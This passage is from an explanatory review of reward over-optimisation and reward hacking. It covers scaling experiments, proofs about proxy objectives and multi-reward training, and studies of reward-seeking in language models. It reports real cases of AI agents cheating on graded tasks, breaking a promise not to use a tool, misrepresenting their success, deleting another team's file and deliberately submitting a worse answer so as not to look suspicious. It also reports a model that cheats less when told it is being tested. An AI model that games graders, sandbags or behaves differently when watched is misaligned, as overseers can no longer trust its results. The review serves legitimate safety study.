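Aouad and colleagues followed the 2022 design with newer models. The gold reward model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers, ran best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. In place of reinforcement learning, they reweighted the same answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, without training a policy.

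For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, Aouad and colleagues' formula, a straight line in √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M explained 57.1%. Growth clearly slows as data accumulates, but the square root is harder to confirm. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the formula when noise changed a third of the labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The difference is clearer for the two larger proxies, where statistical tests favour the square root when the labels are noise-free. The paper's headline fits of 97% to 99% are also for noise-free labels; with noise, they were about 95% to 96%.

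These fits concern the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold score, which a designer cannot see in practice, so the experiment is more direct evidence for the claim about what data can achieve than for the rule for setting K.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. According to Aouad and colleagues, 2024 work by Rafailov and others found the same rise and fall with these methods.

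The reason is that the policy still contains an implicit proxy. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Conversely, any policy implies a reward for each answer, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known of these methods, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these implied rewards to the comparisons.

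The loss depends only on the difference between two implied rewards, so it can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose a preferred answer and a rejected answer each start at 10% probability, and training moves them to 5% and 1%. The log-ratios are now −0.69 and −2.30, so the loss on this pair has improved. But the two answers have together lost 14 percentage points of probability, which have gone to answers that nobody compared.

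### When the gold standard is itself a proxy

Experiments with a gold reward model measure how far a proxy drifts from another learned score, which has flaws of its own. Gao and colleagues concede that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when a rater picks an answer that only looks right.

Errors in the gold model could bias the curves in either direction. If the proxy and the gold model share a flaw, such as rewarding flattery, optimisation will exploit it and raise the gold score, so people's real opinion of the answers would start to fall before the measured peak. This risk was considerable in the 2022 experiments because every model came from the GPT-3 family. On the other hand, a heavily optimised policy writes text unlike anything the gold model was trained on, so the gold model may give low scores to answers that people would have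 liked, in which case part of the measured fall would be an artefact.

So a designer shouldn't take a figure such as 4 nats from these experiments as a safe limit for a product. The general pattern is better supported. The proxies learned from perfectly consistent labels, produced by a gold model built much like them, which is easier than learning from human choices, and they still failed when optimised hard. The tests by Gui and colleagues in the previous section needed no gold model, because each answer was known to be right or wrong, and accuracy still fell for some reward models as n grew.

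Another limit, which has become more pressing, is that Gao and colleagues assumed their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Reward-seeking during capability training

Current models can reason about how they are being scored. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a way to measure how much this affects behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. Reward hacking is different, because a model may learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader.

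As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers another. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies follow the grader's supposed preference.

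The documents need to describe the preferences of both parties to the conflict. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

Most of the tests concerned matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly all cases, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning that built the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over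 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences influenced behaviour more as training went on. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, behaviour changed comparatively little. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later snapshots were just better at absorbing the documents.

Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete the task only by using that tool.

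| Snapshot | Broke promise: grader said to reward completion | Broke promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was therefore more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same pattern. Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, which probably made promise-keeping more likely overall, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than the levels.

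Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that had learned to tamper with unit tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader.

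The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main tests. The snapshots are not the model OpenAI released. The study shows that capability training can produce reward-seeking, but does not estimate how much remains in a finished model.

### Cheating rates in current models

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. News reports in December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated far less than their rivals seemed to suggest otherwise. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.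 *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what counts as cheating: interfering with the scoring, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or doing something that was off limits. One agent, asked to free space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
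| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

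The benchmark compares models with one another, so it can't show by itself that cheating has declined. Earlier tests found high rates of cheating, but they used different tasks, many of them harder or easier to exploit than Gray Swan's. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

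Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) measured about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, which is still in development. The same post makes a rare like-for-like comparison, though in only one environment. That environment was built to tempt agents into a shortcut, which Fable 5.1 took in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%.

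*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that they will rarely cheat in teams. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use, all of which predate the newest models.

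These rates count only detected cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so he plants loopholes in tasks and has a program detect when an agent uses one, which makes the count dependable for those loopholes. Peralice's experience shows how easily a human inspector can be misled. Fable 5.2's solutions looked so honest that Peralice first took the grader's accusations for bugs, and only later noticed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described.

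### Whether less cheating means a different aim

Training might reduce cheating by making a model care about the task as its developers intend. It might instead teach the model that graders now penalise cheating, while it still seeks their approval. Either change would lower the cheating rate on a benchmark, but in the second case the model might still depart from the intended task when it believes that nobody is checking or that the grader would approve of something else.

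The o3 results show that the second possibility is realistic. Anyone who had tested the late snapshot only under the belief that honesty was rewarded would have seen it break a promise 9% of the time, and might have called it fairly trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

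The most direct evidence for the newest models comes from a small test by peralice, who added a line to the tempting environment's prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 evidently behaves differently when told it is being tested, so a rate measured in an obvious test may understate the rate elsewhere.

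This still does not show that Fable 5.2 seeks reward. A model that wanted to help could also respond to the added line, because it makes clear that the shortcut would spoil the measurement. The same ambiguity led Højmark and colleagues to set the grader against another party. Peralice calls the work very tentative; it took a couple of days and used the line that had seemed most telling in earlier tests.

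The low rates are good for users whichever explanation is right, but they do not establish that the aim has changed. The contrastive method could test this on released models by checking whether they stay honest when they believe the grader rewards something else, though it may not work for much longer. Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt set the grader's preference against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. They implant beliefs through training partly to avoid this reaction, but they think more capable models will probably notice the implant.

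## How optimising part of a goal can destroy the rest

A policy can cause damage by optimising a proxy even if it doesn't seek reward and has no information about being graded. If the proxy counts only some parts of a goal, and all the parts compete for the same time or money, ordinary optimisation takes resources away from the parts the proxy leaves out.

Economists described this problem before AI researchers did. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed contracts for workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, such as teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they are divided. The school asks for 25 hours on tested skills and 15 on encouraging curiosity. If the school then adds a bonus for test scores, the teacher can earn more without working longer, and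 so moves the 15 hours to test preparation. Holmström and Milgrom proved that if the school needs both kinds of teaching, the best contract for such a teacher has no bonus. The result depends on the tasks competing for the same hours. If test preparation also made pupils curious, a bonus would do less harm.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides its capacity between its owner's firm and an unauthorised task with a proxy score. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score, but the score grows only logarithmically with diverted capacity, so each extra unit adds less than the last. The agent stops diverting capacity when the next unit would cost more in profit than it would add in score.

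### A help desk that counts only speed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an agent that values nothing but its proxy. Their model has four main premises:

- The true objective depends on several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The proxy counts some of these attributes and ignores at least one.
- All the attributes draw on shared resources, so the agent eventually has to reduce one to increase another.
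- The agent keeps optimising the same proxy until the score approaches its highest possible value.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a two-attribute example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which we can adapt to a help desk with 20 staff. The true objective is speed plus accuracy, and the proxy is speed alone. Speed and accuracy each equal the base-2 logarithm of the number of staff assigned to them, so doubling the staff adds one point and halving them removes one. A fractional number of staff includes part of one person's time.

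| Staff on speed | Staff on accuracy | Speed (proxy) | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| 19.99 | 0.01 | 4.32 | −6.64 | −2.32 |

At first, moving staff to speed improves the service, because speed was understaffed. True value peaks at an even split and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Between the last two rows, speed rises by 0.07 points and accuracy falls by 6.64.

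Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise, the agent could take a little more from an ignored attribute and use it to raise the proxy. This alone does not show that the final state is bad, since the ignored attributes might hardly matter.

Their main theorem adds a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the budget or is worth less than any chosen level. The help desk meets this condition because the budget limits both attributes from above, so a very low value of one makes the total very low. Under compactness, optimising any proxy that ignores an attribute eventually drives true value below any chosen level, provided that the ignored attribute can fall far enough. At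 the help desk, true value can fall below zero only if accuracy can fall below about −4.3.

Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns or rising costs. Neth gives an example with neither. The two attributes can total at most 5, and the proxy counts only the one worth twice as much as the other. Every transfer to the counted attribute therefore raises true value.

### Which premise each remedy removes

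Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the agent hold constant every attribute left out of the proxy. The attributes in the proxy then can't improve by taking resources from the others. Suppose 4 staff work on speed, 12 on accuracy, and 4 are idle. The agent can move the idle staff to speed, which raises true value from 5.58 to 6.58, and must then stop. If nobody is idle, it can't move anyone. But designers would have to protect a large set of attributes that they may not be able to list.

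A second remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals, so that the agent no longer optimises one proxy indefinitely. The designers look at each attribute's sensitivity, meaning how much true value changes per unit of resource, and tell the agent to pursue the most sensitive attributes. With 4 staff on speed and 16 on accuracy, the sensitivities are about 0.36 and 0.09 points per person, so the proxy should count speed. At 10 staff each, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the agent.

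This remedy works only if the agent does not waste resources. A wasteful agent might ruin an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe instruction for such an agent is to switch off immediately. The designers must also be able to react before the agent has changed the world much, and the agent must let them change the proxy.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. If true value is concave and the cost function is convex, the process converges to the best possible state. In the help desk example, however, the goal has only these two attributes, so the combined remedy amounts to giving the agent the true objective. Neth makes a similar objection to the general case. The designers would need to measure each attribute and know its effect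 on true value, but they use a proxy because they can't.

### How far the ignored attribute can fall

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. If accuracy cannot fall below 0, optimising speed can at worst produce the fourth row of the table, which has a true value of 4.25. A help desk that started with 4 staff on each attribute and 12 idle had a true value of 4, so optimising even this crude proxy leaves it better off.

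Compactness also excludes any true objective with a lower bound. Suppose we pass the sum of speed and accuracy through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The new objective ranks the states in the same order, and optimising speed still leads to the same corner, but compactness no longer holds because no state is worth less than 0.

Neth's Actual Balance condition holds if some attribute the proxy ignores starts above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than at the start. The condition holds with 8 staff on each attribute, because the true value is 6 and no arrangement with accuracy at 0 has a true value above 4.25. It fails for the desk with 4 staff on each.

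Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but designers can apply it by asking whether they would accept the ignored attribute at its minimum in return for the best possible score on everything else. None of these theorems predicts how soon the decline will begin, because they concern only where optimisation ends.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

The help desk depends on a particular budget and a particular form of true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a more general question, which is whether improving a policy by the proxy could ever make it worse by the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that

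true reward of A < true reward of B, and proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B

A proxy and a true reward are an unhackable pair if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The proxy may still give two policies the same value when their true rewards differ.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, because the kitchen adds at most 1, which never outweighs a room that the proxy counts.

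That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. Their proxy rewards are 0.5 and 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can increase one while decreasing the other. They prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, this holds over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. Neither case is much use to a designer, because the first requires a perfect proxy and the second requires a proxy or true reward that doesn't distinguish between policies.

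The proof is geometric. We can describe each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less if the designers discount future rewards. A policy's expected reward is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which expected reward rises steadily.

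Suppose there are two visit counts. The true reward weights both by 1, while the proxy weights the first by 1 and the second by 0. Raising the first count by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.2 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. A step like this exists whenever the two rewards point in different directions and the counts can change slightly in any direction. This remains true among policies close to the proxy's optimum, because they still leave room for a small enough step.

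The policies in a finite set are separate points, so a harmful step may not lead to another policy in the set. A designer can start with the true reward and rotate its direction until two policies tie. The resulting proxy treats those two policies as equal but doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set with at least two policies whose visit counts differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that tells them apart must either match the true reward's ranking or reverse it.

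It can still be possible to guarantee that a proxy is unhackable over a small enough set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to two policies, the reference policy and the policy that maximises the repaired proxy. The second policy therefore cannot score higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy but lower on the true reward. The proof does not cover other policies that training might pass through or stop at.

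The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy that values the bedroom at 1.01 instead of 1 is hackable, even though optimising it would lose almost none of the true reward. Policies with a low proxy score and a very high true reward also make a pair hackable, but training is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hacking is ruled out if a pair is unhackable, but it may not occur even if the pair is hackable.

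### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that even a small reward for the step can stop an agent from ever reaching the goal.

The main example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal, and a large value M in the terminal goal. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each time step. From the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state.

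Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at each goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points instead of −1 for the instrumental goal. Staying there earns 5 proxy points per step, while the full cycle earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true reward is −1 per step. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal has the same effect, although 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

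This error can arise when engineers learn a reward from people's choices. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for the health benefits, despite disliking the taste. Similarly, a person comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that ends closer to success. Standard reward learning treats that choice as evidence about the reward earned during the clips, so it assigns the value of the success the person expects later to the state where the clip ends.

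Marklund and colleagues describe the resulting proxy as a blend of true reward and value, where a state's value includes the rewards an optimal agent would go on to earn. In the numerical example, the values of the instrumental and terminal goals are 97 and 99 points above the common state's, respectively. A blend with a little over 2% value is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. They prove that for any fixed share of value above zero, the same failure occurs if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same state, standard reward learning recovers the value function, up to a constant. Comparisons of longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

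The theorem about small blends covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever agents can rarely revisit the most rewarding states but can often revisit promising states with poor rewards. They cite a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there.

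Rewarding progress does not always cause this failure. A 1999 method by Andrew Ng and others gives the agent a bonus for moving to a more promising state and takes it back if the agent returns to the earlier one. Staying in place earns no bonus, so the bonuses do not change the ranking of policies.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that depend only on the outcomes of an agent's actions. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if such an objective is fixed in advance.

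One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the result of a policy chosen without any information, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The second is the result of a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective and might rearrange the world into something useless to people. The definition assumes that the second baseline is much worse, and counts a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

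The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to stay above this threshold:

information ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold a lies above b, which is the average true reward from the best arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. In bits,

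D = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The division by p accounts for contingency plans. The designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve, so they must identify about 1/p safe ones to be reasonably sure that it can achieve at least one.

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. D is then 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Developers train language models on far more text than that. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by suggesting that one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. If a stays at 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if b is about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The theorem does not show that real values of b are anywhere near that small.

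The first theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. In practice these rewards are not independent, which is why reward models are useful. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes, but none between groups. Both theorems assume that an outcome's desirability is unrelated to whether the agent can achieve it.

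The paper's proofs show that a fixed objective needs a great deal of information if good outcomes are rare, hard to achieve and hard to infer from one another. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. The proofs do not cover cases where designers keep correcting the objective. The paper also proves that some proxy with limited information can do better than an uninformed policy if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

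### Whether catastrophic proxies are likely

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a proxy that passes a strict test could still be catastrophic. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives human value to its minimum, whatever the method or starting point.

In the simplest case, the world has finitely many states, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy and human values differ. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, it is wrong about only one setting, yet an agent that maximises it will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could match human values on all but one of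 them and still lead to catastrophe.

Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test of this kind that allows some disagreement, however small. They take the human value function and add a narrow spike at the worst state, which raises that state's proxy value to the maximum. The spike can be so narrow that random tests almost never detect it.

Their last case is closer to the help desk, because the proxy must count every attribute that people value. At least one such proxy still leads to the worst state on the frontier, which is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. At the help desk, a proxy that gives speed 19 times the weight of accuracy assigns 19 people to speed and one to accuracy. If accuracy cannot fall below 0, ignoring it would lead to the same result. A fully catastrophic proxy of this kind requires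 an unusual set of possible states, and the authors call it "not terribly natural".

Cross and colleagues' theorems show only that at least one harmful proxy passes the test, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which every proxy that omits an attribute eventually does harm. Cross and colleagues state that their result for continuous worlds does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. They add that the proxy in their proof is not particularly natural, and that they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

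Given this admission, the paper shows only that agreement on almost all states cannot by itself rule out catastrophe under unlimited optimisation, not that a developer who tests for such agreement should expect one. Every theorem in the paper would still hold if training produced a spiked proxy only once in a trillion runs.

To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how often training produces each possible proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from evidence that machine-learning models favour simple functions, but the estimate would depend on how researchers defined simplicity. Gui and colleagues found milder failures in a few real reward models, but their tests cannot show how often much stronger optimisation would fail.

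## How adding up useful rewards can defeat the main one

If a proxy leaves out part of a goal, designers can add a component reward for the missing part. The help desk, for example, could reward accuracy as well as speed. But each component reward is itself a proxy, and training uses only the combined total. A policy can therefore raise the total through whichever component is easiest to increase, even if the most important one falls.

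In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues report what they believe is the first study of over-optimisation with a reward made of several parts. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One part of the reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human-written line. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers evaluated the trained model with an average of other measures of text quality and variety, rather than with human ratings.

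Training policies on one component reward at a time, with no KL penalty, made the evaluation score rise and then fall in each case, as in the single-proxy experiments. A surface was then fitted to these results, with the evaluation score as its height and the two rewards as its axes. Its highest point did not match the two separate turning points.

As an invented example, let x and y be the gains in the two rewards, and suppose true quality is x + y − x² − y² − xy. If y stays at 0, quality peaks at x = 0.5, and the same holds for y if x stays at 0. But raising both rewards to 0.5 gives a quality of 0.25, no better than raising only one. The best combination is one third each, which gives 0.33. The xy term represents damage that grows when both rewards are high, perhaps because both reinforce the same bad habit. A designer who measured each reward's peak separately would push both rewards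 too far.

### Weights that change during training

Moskovitz and colleagues used the two reward values at the joint turning point as targets. They trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing each reward to its target. Each component reward has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts. The multiplier rises while the reward is below its target and falls while it is above. In the version that worked best, the multiplier can become negative, which penalises the policy for overshooting the target.

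This method scored higher in evaluation than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Raising the targets by 10% led to over-optimisation, and lowering them by 10% made the score level off too early. The joint targets also worked better than the separate ones. This is stronger evidence for the joint turning point than the fitted surface alone, because no single run had reached the surface's peak.

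Designers need some access to the true objective to find the method's targets. They could instead use measurements of that objective to stop training early, but one stopping time may not suit two rewards that start doing harm at different points. The study tested only one small model and two rewards, and its evaluation score was itself a proxy.

### When the easier reward wins

The rewards in that study were imperfect measures of good conversation. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sum of rewards can fail even when each reward measures exactly what it should. The setup has a main reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an auxiliary reward, such as 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one.

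In Li and colleagues' model, the policy chooses among three actions for a single prompt. One action earns nothing. The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the main reward with probability η, which they call the compatibility of the two rewards. The main-favouring action earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, which they call the success rate on the main task, and otherwise earns nothing.

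Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so the rewards rarely go together but the main task is fairly easy.

| Outcome | Auxiliary-favouring action | Main-favouring action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 10% | 10% |
| Auxiliary reward only | 90% | 0% |
| Main reward only | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |

If each reward has a weight of one half, the auxiliary-favouring action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, and the main-favouring action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. If the true objective gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the auxiliary-favouring action is worth 0.19 and the main-favouring action 0.83. The equal-weight total therefore ranks the worse action higher.

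In general, the auxiliary-favouring action leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (credit for one reward alone)

The lead disappears only if η or ρ equals 1. A 90% success rate on the main task isn't enough to remove it, because a policy can produce a short answer every time.

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO, this lead, however small, makes the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action approach 1 from any starting policy if η and ρ are both below 1. Their theorem covers any symmetric aggregation rule (one whose result stays the same if the two rewards are swapped) that gives more credit for one reward than for none, and never less for two than for one.

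The proof compares the two actions case by case. In the example, both actions earn both rewards in 10% of cases. In another 81%, each earns exactly one reward, so a symmetric rule gives them equal credit. In the remaining 9%, the auxiliary-favouring action earns one reward and the main-favouring action earns none. Raising an answer's reward never lowers its GRPO advantage if the rest of the group stays the same, so the auxiliary-favouring action has the higher average advantage whatever the current policy is.

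The main-favouring action can still become more common at first, because GRPO changes an action's probability more when the policy chooses it often. Li and colleagues calculated what happens to a policy that starts with a 50% chance of the useless action, 5% of the auxiliary-favouring one and 45% of the main-favouring one. While the useless action is common, both other actions score above the group average, and the main-favouring action's probability grows faster because it starts higher. Once the useless action has almost disappeared, the other two are compared almost entirely with each other. Advantages average zero across a group, so the auxiliary-favouring action then has a positive average advantage and the main-favouring action has a negative one. True value rises and then falls towards 0.19.

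The theorem shows where training ends up but not how long it takes. This calculation took about 10,000 updates to reach 99%, and one with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 took about a million. The theorem also assumes a single prompt and average updates, whereas real training uses sampled answers and one set of parameters for many prompts.

### Short guesses and empty programs

Li and colleagues therefore also trained language models, mostly Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The main reward was for solving mathematics problems, and the auxiliary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four answers is correct. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, including those from training with a "gate" that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct.

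| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

When the two rewards had equal weights, the model stopped working through problems and guessed. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the smaller model replied "1" with no working. The correct answer is 4, which takes a few lines to work out. The guessing 4B model still scored higher than the untrained one, because guesses are sometimes right. The two rewards were compatible, since the model trained only on correctness sometimes gave short, correct answers.

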